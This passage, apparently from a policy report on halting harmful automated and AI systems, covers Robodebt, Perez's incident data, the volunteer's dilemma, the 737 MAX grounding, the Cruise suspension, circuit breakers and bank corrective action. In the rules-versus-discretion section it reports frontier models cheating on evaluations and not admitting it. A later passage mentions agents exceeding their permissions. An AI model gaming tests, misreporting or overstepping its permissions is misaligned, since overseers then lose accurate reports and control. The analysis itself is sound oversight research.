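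This is a good answer if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it. It is weaker if progress slows or many companies reach the same level together, because the surveillance would then be a large burden with little benefit. Barnett and Scher were also less confident in their earlier paper. They rated the risk of a lasting global dictatorship or similar outcome as medium both under an international halt and in a lightly regulated world like today's. They rated this risk as high only under a US government project to race ahead and dominate AI. They do not expect light regulation to last, which may explain why they later described the current path as much more dangerous.

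Shared control by the United States and China would offer limited protection to people in other countries. The two governments might check each other's ambitions, but they could also agree on rules that suited them both. Neither would have much reason to object if the other used the research ban against its own citizens.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the desirability and feasibility of international restraint as hard questions. It argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Governments might then adopt in weeks measures they now consider impossible, so it would be safer to decide before an emergency what limits to place on any body that could order a halt.

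### The smallpox deadline

Even a narrow agreement with a deadline can fail. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories destroyed their virus samples or handed them over until only two official stocks remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1990 a WHO expert committee recommended destroying both by the end of 1993.

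That date passed, and so did another in 1995. In 1996 the Assembly agreed on June 30, 1999. As that deadline approached, it allowed the two countries to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended the permission without setting a new date, which it would choose when research results allowed governments to agree. Debates in 2011 and 2014 did not produce a date, and both stocks still existed in the mid-2020s.

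The countries that wanted to keep the virus had serious reasons. Scientists used it to test new drugs and safer vaccines, which they could not test in the usual way because there were no smallpox patients left. Officials also feared that somebody had kept a secret stock, especially after a former Soviet official described a large smallpox weapons programme. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a US government storeroom in Maryland. A few years later, Canadian scientists showed that they could build the related horsepox virus from DNA ordered by mail, so destroying the official stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone.

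Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks replied that keeping them was dangerous. In 1978, virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, had infected and killed a medical photographer. The case for keeping the stocks for research also weakened as the research succeeded, since American regulators had approved two smallpox drugs by 2021. But no known outbreak has come from either official stock, so the delay in destroying them may have been reasonable.

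An AI deadline would be harder to keep than the smallpox one, because frontier models run in many data centers and bring in billions of dollars, while the smallpox virus was in two known places and earned nobody any money. Governments could again justify delay by saying that they needed dangerous models for defensive research, or that a rival had probably kept a hidden copy, and some of those claims might be true.

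The smallpox agreement left the virus in place whenever governments failed to agree on a date for destroying it. MIRI's draft does the opposite for the largest training runs, which would remain banned until the United States and China both accepted a change. But a deployed model would keep running while they argued about when to shut it down, much as the virus remained in place.

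## When many could stop a system and nobody does

The deadlines for destroying the smallpox stocks passed because governments could not agree to destroy them. Australia's national government, by contrast, needed nobody else's consent to end Robodebt, its automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, yet the scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Lawyers, tribunal members, an ombudsman and several ministers had reason to doubt it, and some could have ended it years earlier.

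Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but it is one of the best-documented failures to stop an automated system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared recipients' reported earnings with annual figures from the tax office, and staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year by hand. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department planned to use Robodebt to pursue about 867,000 past mismatches with as little human involvement as possible.

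A letter told the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If the recipient did not reply, or only confirmed the annual total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt. It could also add a 10% penalty. Some of the earnings dated back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

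Averaging works only for people with steady incomes. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The system would spread the $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, count $500 of income in each fortnight when she reported no income, and bill her for benefits to which she was entitled.

### The legal advice of 2014

Human Services ran the payments, but another department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. That year, Human Services' own analysts found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. In February 2015, Human Services told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation.

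By the time Cabinet considered the plan in March, officials had removed every explicit reference to averaging and now said that no legislation was needed. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and Cabinet approved it. A summary of the Commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, blames Morrison for not asking why the legal problem had disappeared. It also says that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, avoided looking too closely at how the scheme could work without averaging, because the minister wanted it to go ahead.

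The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later concluded that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. Canberra Daily reported that investigators attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

### Ministers and officials in early 2017

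Human Services began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By January, the press had run many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and the national association of welfare charities had written to the government explaining why averaging produced them. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point.

The human services minister, Alan Tudge, made the system easier to use and required a staff member to be involved before it averaged anyone's income. He believed Cabinet's decision obliged him to keep the system's main features, though he could have taken his concerns to a more senior minister. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a full review. Christian Porter, then the social services minister, never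 asked his department for its legal advice.

The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on January 6, 2017, because the department had never obtained any on Robodebt's use of averaging. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, one of the department's lawyers, told a colleague that the arguments in favour were "weak" and urged the department to consult the government's central legal office.

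The Commission found that the department's permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had the request dropped because she worried the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. It also inferred that the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, did not recommend outside advice because she knew her superiors did not want it. The anti-corruption investigators later concluded that neither woman had engaged in corrupt conduct.

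### The tribunal and the Ombudsman

On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal could cancel the appellant's debt but could not end the scheme. Human Services corrected the individual cases it lost and continued averaging everyone else's income.

The department could have appealed such rulings to a higher level of the tribunal, where the legal question would have become public. First-level rulings were not public, which made them easier to ignore. Carney, quoted by the University of Sydney (2023), says the department appealed none of 220 cases. A transcript from the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives the figure as 424. The official in charge of appeals admitted to the Commission that she had never read the March ruling (The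 New Daily, 2023).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies but cannot order them to stop anything, began an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services did not tell his office about the 2014 legal advice. The department obtained new advice from one of the lawyers who had written the 2014 advice, who now said that the government could use averaging "as a last resort". The Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that a colleague had pressured the lawyer.

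The Ombudsman's office then learned from another document that Social Services had once thought new legislation necessary, and asked why. Social Services sent both pieces of advice and falsely said that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme. The anti-corruption investigators found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

The head of Social Services also signed a letter saying the scheme followed the law, without checking whether it did. In April, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the legislation, and ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was legal.

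The Ombudsman had another chance in early 2019, when he drafted a section questioning whether averaging was lawful. The new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he took the section out. Two weeks later, government lawyers gave her department advice that contradicted her assurance. She did not correct her assurance, and the Ombudsman's report came out without the section.

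### The court cases of 2019

The law firm Clayton Utz had given Social Services similar advice in August 2018, in a draft that said averaging was not permitted. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and the draft did not reach the minister. The Commission thought the official responsible might have delayed because the advice would be awkward for Campbell, who by then headed Social Services. Holmes called this habit of leaving advice in draft an "alarming feature", according to Lawyers Weekly.

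Madeleine Masterton, who had received a Robodebt notice, sued in February 2019. Human Services recalculated her debt on other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In March, government lawyers advised that she had a good chance of winning and suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. The department took five months to send him the question. He answered on September 24 that averaging could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income.

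Another five weeks passed before the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, learned of this opinion. On November 19 he announced that the government would no longer create debts from averaged income alone. Eight days later, with the government's agreement, the Federal Court made an order against it in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

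Perez classifies Robodebt as a system that a court stopped, although the government ended averaging just before the order. The lawsuits were still the main reason it ended. An unfavourable tribunal ruling had overturned only one debt and was not made public, whereas a Federal Court judgment would have been public and applied to the whole method. The government could avoid such a judgment only by settling, and new plaintiffs kept coming forward.

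### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Robodebt was eventually stopped, but in 972 of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez examined (80%), nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. The 972 include systems that were withdrawn after the harm was complete. One was a security robot at a Californian shopping mall that ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days.

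Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies 58 and courts 41. Platforms and cloud providers made another 34 by cutting a system off. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32 incidents, although that is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

Perez also asked what could have happened in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340 of them (35%), somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In another 506, the technology to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to develop the technology first.

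| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For AI agents, which in this study include driverless cars and robots, technology was missing in 30 of 35 such incidents. But people stopped agents more often than other systems (32% of incidents, against 18% for systems that were not agents and did not assist human decisions). This may be because people are more wary of machines that act on their own or because such machines are more dangerous, but Perez's data cannot show which.

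The 80% figure for incidents without a stop is more reliable than the explanations for it. The two AI models that classified the incidents agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. Resolving the disputed cases differently would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

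The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, though he accepted that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. A reader who thinks unreliable screening is the main obstacle would move many incidents into the technology column. The database also covers only reported incidents, so it probably misses many systems that were stopped early.

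### What makes organisations give a system up

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, a research group, documents 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand cancelled, paused or banned automated systems. Only 31 of the cases involved systems already in use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition, and the other 12 involved systems that had not got past development or a trial.

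The most common reason was an agency's own doubt about whether the system worked, a factor in 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical journalism to 24 and legal action to 19. Politicians intervened in only 8. Many decisions had several causes. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had attracted investigative or critical press coverage.

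These numbers don't measure how often such pressure works, because Redden and colleagues did not look for systems that stayed in use despite it. Robodebt had faced protests, hostile coverage and adverse rulings by March 2017, and it continued for more than two and a half years after that.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns, including 16 against algorithms that stayed in use, and describe six phases leading to abandonment. People discover a harm, gather evidence about its cause and publicise it. They then argue with the system's owner, who decides whether to give the system up and, if so, shuts it down. Campaigns can return to an earlier phase, and owners can delay the process by ignoring or discrediting their critics. In the Robodebt case, the Commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

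One of the campaigns concerned an algorithm that Arkansas used to set disabled people's hours of home care. It drastically cut many people's hours, and nobody in the state could explain one recipient's cut to her. The state abandoned it three years later, after a court invalidated it. As with Robodebt, officials resisted for years, and the people affected had to find lawyers before anyone with authority would act.

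### The volunteer's dilemma

Before dawn on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez describes security footage in which riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Such inaction is unusual. Perez cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

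Game theorists study a simple version of this problem, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Each of N people gains b if at least one of them acts, but whoever acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing. A person alone would act, because b − c is more than nothing. In a group, each person would prefer that somebody else act.

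If the members of the group cannot coordinate and all reason the same way, each will act with the same probability, which in equilibrium makes acting and waiting equally attractive. Let q be the chance that any one person waits. Acting is worth b − c. Waiting is worth b unless the other N − 1 people all wait too, so on average it is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)). The two are equal when q^(N−1) = c/b, so the chance that nobody acts, q^N, is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

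If acting costs a quarter of what it gains for each person, so that c/b = 0.25, the results are as follows:

| Number of holders | Chance that a given holder acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 20 | 7% | 23% |

In this example, giving more authorities the power to stop a system makes it more likely that nobody will stop it, though the chance never rises above 25%. Most of the increase comes with the first few extra authorities, so a power shared among five is nearly as risky as one shared among twenty. The model assumes that all of them see the same danger, which may not be true of the European Union's divided recall powers.

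### Where the model fits Robodebt and where it fails

People who acted against Robodebt could suffer for it. Carney testified that he lost his tribunal post after ruling against the government five times (The New Daily, 2024). In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) reports that public servants who voiced concerns said they felt silenced, and that some left the service.

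People in authority could also leave the problem to others, as the model predicts. Tudge deferred to Cabinet, and later ministers relied on the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had given substantial weight to a letter from the head of Social Services, who had relied on his staff.

But the model assumes that everyone who could act would benefit from a stop. Welfare recipients stood to gain most from ending Robodebt, but they had no power to end it. A senior official who ended the scheme would have given up promised savings and perhaps a career, mostly for the benefit of strangers. A holder for whom c is larger than b never acts, even if no one else can. So giving the head of Human Services sole responsibility would probably have changed little.

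Some people did act, but Robodebt continued. Carney ruled against the scheme, Gladman questioned the legal arguments, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell about her concerns in January 2017. In the model, one volunteer is enough to end the harm, but none of these three had the authority to end the scheme. The model also leaves out concealment, which misled the Ombudsman.

An official who misses one chance to stop a system may also find it harder to take the next, even as the evidence against the system improves. When Leon took over Human Services, Musolino could have told her that the legal case for averaging was weak. The Commission reasoned that this would have raised questions about why Musolino had not said so in 2017.

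The volunteer's dilemma could explain at most 340 of the incidents in Perez's study, those in which somebody had the means to stop a system but did not use them. His figures do not include how many people could have acted in each incident, so we cannot use them to test whether a stop was less likely when more people had the means to make it.

### A named holder, a duty and protection

The volunteer's dilemma has other equilibria, in which one particular holder always acts and the rest never do. That holder gets b − c, which is no worse than the average result when everyone is guessing whether someone else will act, and the others get the full b. The holders only need to know whose job it is, so a law can help simply by naming someone. Korea's emergency shutdown power does not do this, because every central agency holds it.

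After Robodebt, it seems wise to give the power to stop a system to someone who does not have to deliver its savings or profits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not propose letting it suspend a system. Without that power, the body might end up like the Ombudsman in 2017, which depended on the departments it was checking and could only publish a report.

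A duty to act gives each holder more to lose by waiting. Suppose that if none of five holders acts, each faces a penalty as large as the benefit they failed to secure. With the numbers used above, the chance that nobody acts falls from 18% to 7%. Halving what each holder loses by acting would have the same effect.

The duty has to be specific. Australian law already required the head of Social Services to give "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, but this achieved nothing. The Commission wanted departments to bring important rulings to senior officials' attention, and to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. It also proposed a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

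These rules would make it harder for officials to claim ignorance, but they would not require anyone to stop an unlawful system. A stronger rule would give an agency that loses on a point of law one month to either appeal or suspend the practice. Under that rule, Human Services could not have kept correcting individual debts while creating others in the same way.

Penalties also have to be likely and reasonably prompt. The anti-corruption findings against Withnell and Wilson came eleven and nine years after the conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because key admissions they made were inadmissible in a criminal court.

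People risk less by stopping a system when their jobs are protected. Tribunal members could serve fixed terms that the government they rule against has no say in renewing. Officials who halt a system in good faith could keep their jobs even if the halt proves unnecessary. Because this would also make it easier to stop systems carelessly or for bad reasons, the protection could cover only short halts that the official explains in writing.

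The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's numbered recommendations, some only in principle. According to BTW Media, the government's progress update of March 2026 still listed important work on automated decisions and auditing as unfinished.

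## Automatic triggers compared with case-by-case judgment

Officials who doubted Robodebt could always wait for more advice. An automatic trigger set in advance removes the option to wait. Few such triggers have operated on AI systems, but stock exchanges and bank supervisors have used them for decades. Aviation and road safety regulators have relied more on case-by-case judgment.

### The argument for binding oneself

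The best-known argument for rules comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott imagined a government that understands the economy, shares its citizens' goals and takes the whole future into account. They showed that even this government will usually get worse results by doing what is best at each moment than by following a well-chosen rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, protecting the houses is worth the cost of dams and levees. People know the government will protect the houses, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams and levees. If the government could bind itself never to protect the area, nobody would build there and it would not need them.

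The algebra for two periods is short. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what people do in each period, π₂ for the government's policy in the second period, and S for social welfare. By the second period people have already chosen x₁, so a government doing its best from then on treats x₁ as fixed. But people chose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. The government therefore ignores this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

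The first factor measures how much the expected policy changed people's earlier behaviour, and the second measures how much that change affected welfare. Deciding later is as good as committing early only if one of the factors is zero.

The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose hospitals use a diagnostic system that has an even chance of developing a dangerous fault, which would do 10 units of harm to patients. Switching the system off would cause a loss of 4 units if the hospitals had kept enough staff to work without it, and 15 if they had not. Keeping the staff costs 1 unit. A regulator who waits for the fault before deciding will switch off the system only if the staff are still there, because without them the shutdown would do more damage than the fault. If the hospitals expect one another to let the staff go, they can all do so without fearing a shutdown, and the expected loss is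 5 units.

If a binding rule required a shutdown, the hospitals would keep the staff, because 1 unit would save them an expected 5.5. The expected loss would fall to 3 units: 1 for the staff, plus a 50% chance of losing 4. The rule helps even though the regulator in the example is honest and well informed.

In *Rules vs. Discretion After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) notes that this result was surprising because people usually blame bad government on greedy rulers or conflicting interests. Kydland and Prescott write that the problem is "not due to myopia". A more familiar reason for rules is that officials put off decisions that would embarrass them, as they did with Robodebt. Better officials might avoid such delays, but they would still face the flood plain problem.

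### What a rule can miss

Kydland and Prescott showed that some rule would do better than discretion, but finding that rule is hard when nobody knows what the next failure will look like. A rule written for chatbots that give dangerous advice might not cover an agent that breaks into another company's network.

A company can also prepare for a threshold that it knows about. Perez recalls that Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. An AI model, unlike a car, might also cheat without being programmed to. Perez cites a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it. A trigger tied to a test score could therefore fail because the company trained its model to pass or the model found its own way to do so.

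Officials using judgment would see the same misleading score, but they could order a different test or act on a suspicion that no rule covers. How well they use this freedom depends partly on how they handle incomplete evidence, which was the main difficulty for aviation regulators in March 2019.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Together, the crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down.

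After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quickly assessed the risk and required pilots to use a revised emergency procedure. It told Boeing to deal with the software but let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX 8 crash, regulators around the world had the same few facts. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day. It said the crashes had "some degree of similarity" because both planes were new and had crashed during takeoff, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). A day later, the European Union's regulator, EASA, suspended flights as a "precautionary measure".

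The FAA waited to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, later said the agency had been "resolute that we would not take action until we had data" (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019). Shepardson reports that FAA officials were frustrated with foreign regulators for grounding the plane before any data linked the two crashes.

Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, describes a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. According to the review, engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing recommended grounding the plane before the agency did so, because the two crashes looked similar. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but the draft never reached managers for review because it lacked detailed flight data. Other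 evidence suggested that the crashes did not involve the same system.

On March 13, the FAA grounded the plane because of new satellite tracking data and wreckage from the crash site. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2019), cited only "some similarities" that justified investigating a possible shared cause. China had reached much the same conclusion two days earlier with weaker evidence.

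No 737 MAX crashed during those two days, though the FAA could not have known that in advance. A rule that required a grounding after two similar crashes of a new aircraft would have stopped the plane immediately. A rule based on the FAA's numerical risk standard might not have, because nobody could finish the calculation without flight data. The regulators mainly disagreed about what to do while the data were missing. China and Europe grounded the plane until someone could show it was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence of danger before grounding it. Regulators can settle that question with a rule before an accident, when nobody yet knows which manufacturer will bear the cost.

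The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual process, which HSToday describes as flexible by design so that engineers can use their judgment. In this case the engineers favoured a grounding, but the flexibility let senior officials wait. The inspector general's first recommendation was that the FAA document how it makes such decisions.

### Twenty months on the ground

Case-by-case judgment worked better for deciding when the plane could return. The order would last until the head of the FAA decided that the ban was no longer necessary to deal with an emergency. In the meantime, airlines could get special permits for flights without passengers, such as those to a repair base.

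The FAA (2020) reported that its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, which identified seven safety issues. Boeing had to make the software compare two sensors and limit how far it could push the nose down. Another issue was a rare fault in the flight-control computers that would have required pilots to react in time. Boeing and the FAA found this fault by re-examining the whole system, so a list of repairs drawn up on the day of the grounding would probably have missed it.

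The FAA often delegated such checks to Boeing, but it checked these changes itself. It also consulted experts who had not helped approve the original design. When it lifted the ban in November 2020, airlines still had to test the sensors on each plane before flying it. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded after crashes*. Few holders of such power could impose that cost without a strong legal position, and the FAA had one because the law already let it issue emergency orders with immediate effect.

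### California suspends Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits after a crash in 2023, partly because it did not have all the facts. On October 2, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and travelled about 20 feet with the pedestrian still underneath.

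The next day, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the company did not mention that the car had moved again, and the department learned this from another agency. The department received the full video on October 13 and suspended the permits on October 24. *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns* reports the company's response that it had shared the material quickly and without being asked.

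State rules said that the department "shall immediately suspend" a testing permit when public safety requires it. Although this is worded like an automatic trigger, an official has to decide what safety requires. That discretion was useful here because the car had been operating under Cruise's permit for public service, not its testing permit. The department reasoned that test cars might behave in the same dangerous way, so it suspended the driverless testing permit too, but let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver.

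The suspension had no fixed length. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the California DMV gave Cruise the steps for reinstatement and would decide whether the company had completed them. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. The company soon halted its driverless taxis across the country, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

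Regulators had used their judgment less cautiously before the accident. San Francisco had asked the Public Utilities Commission, a second state agency with power over driverless cars, to impose safety requirements before allowing more of them in the city. After the suspension, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) again urged the commission to reverse what the San Francisco City Attorney called an "unlimited expansion".

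An automatic suspension after any injury would have taken Cruise's cars off the road by October 3. It would also have stopped them after many collisions that other drivers caused. A narrower trigger, such as a car moving with a person underneath it, would have depended on footage that officials had not seen. It might work better to suspend a permit whenever a company fails to hand over its complete records within, say, 24 hours of an injury. Officials can check that condition without working out what went wrong.

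### Circuit breakers in the United States

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

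Before 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker had stopped trading on only one day, in October 1997. At that time, exchanges set the trigger as a fixed number of index points, which becomes a smaller percentage of the index as the market rises. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998. AI laws that set thresholds in dollars or computing power could go out of date in a similar way.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the 7% trigger halted trading four times in ten days:

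| Date | Start of the halt | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9, 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | Down 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

A computer checked the index every second and sent out a message when it had fallen 7%, and the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities without any official having to decide whether to stop trading. After each halt, all the shares in the index were trading again within another 15 minutes. The Chicago futures exchange still stopped trading manually. Its staff acted only after hearing of the halt on a conference call, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the minute or so this took.

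The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes jumped around less after trading resumed. But exchanges and trading firms wrote the report, and the market might have calmed anyway. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (SEC, 2022), the US securities regulator made the circuit breaker rules permanent.

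In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey interviews Chen, an MIT finance professor who saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the trigger for a trading halt in March 2020. If Chen is right, all four halts may have been false alarms, but they would still have done little damage because each lasted only 15 minutes.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the first halt began at 1:12 p.m. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that trading resumed, prices fell further and the market closed at 1:33. On January 7, the same sequence closed the market about half an hour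 after it opened.

The regulator suspended the rule that night. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman saying that the rule's negative effect "outweighed its positive effect", although he denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported that the regulator believed the rule had made prices more volatile.

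Analysts told Fortune that the triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, prices had to fall only another two percentage points before the market closed for the day, compared with six points between the first two American triggers. An investor who needed cash had a strong reason to sell in the few minutes before it closed.

Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. Chen and three colleagues built a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, investors dislike holding shares they may soon be unable to sell, so some sell early, and prices have to fall further to attract buyers. The team then examined trading in a US futures contract between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached the trigger, prices became more volatile, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely than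 sharp rises.

Other studies disagree. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body with an interest in the answer, found that traders held back just before the American halts of March 2020. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also found that trading calmed down near the daily price limits on individual Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011, especially when prices were falling. But those limits stop only trades beyond a certain price and do not close the whole market. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus in earlier research, which included evidence for a magnet effect in South Korea and against one in US Treasury bond futures.

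The magnet effect probably occurs in some markets, and is more likely when the threshold is close to ordinary price movements and the halt is long. Chen advises setting wider limits in markets that are normally volatile, and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices.

AI systems could also produce a magnet effect. If people expected a law to require the withdrawal of an open-weight model once the model passed a certain test, they might rush to download it first. Someone misusing a hosted model might work faster if they expected a shutdown soon. For this reason, a person or body that has the authority to order a halt and has decided to use it should usually start the halt before announcing it.

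### Prompt corrective action for banks

US banking law combines triggers with judgment. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover. The losses grew, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991, Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly the value of a bank's assets minus what it owes, so it shows how large a loss the bank can absorb.

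| Condition of the bank | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | Demand a plan to restore capital and restrict the bank's growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Take at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank raise money or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalized (tangible equity of no more than 2% of assets) | Generally close the bank within 90 days |

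Regulators keep some freedom at each level. They choose among the stronger measures, and they can delay closing a bank if they and the federal deposit insurer document why another course would be better. They can also act before a bank reaches any of the levels.

In 2011, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that since 2008 every bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, the fund's losses on these banks were about as large as its losses on failed banks that had not gone through the process. The trigger came too late because capital falls only after a bank records its losses, which may be long after its loans have gone bad, and managers have some room to delay recording them.

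The GAO found that other measures, such as the quality of a bank's loans and its dependence on one industry, gave earlier warnings than the rule did. Regulators had the authority to act on these warnings, but they did so inconsistently and often late. Many of the regulators and experts the GAO consulted still thought the system helped, because it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

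Silicon Valley Bank was a more extreme example in 2023. It was still officially "well capitalized" when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning. The Federal Reserve found in its review that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. The GAO later suggested that Congress consider triggers based on unsafe practices, which regulators can see before a bank's capital falls.

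Like a trigger based on capital, one based on deaths or financial losses from AI would respond only after much of the damage was done. Near misses could give an earlier warning. For instance, a rule could require a regulator to investigate when a company's agents exceed their permissions more than a set number of times in a month. The company would then be tempted to underreport these incidents, as banks are tempted to hide bad loans, so someone outside the company would have to be able to check its records.

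### Sunset laws in the American states

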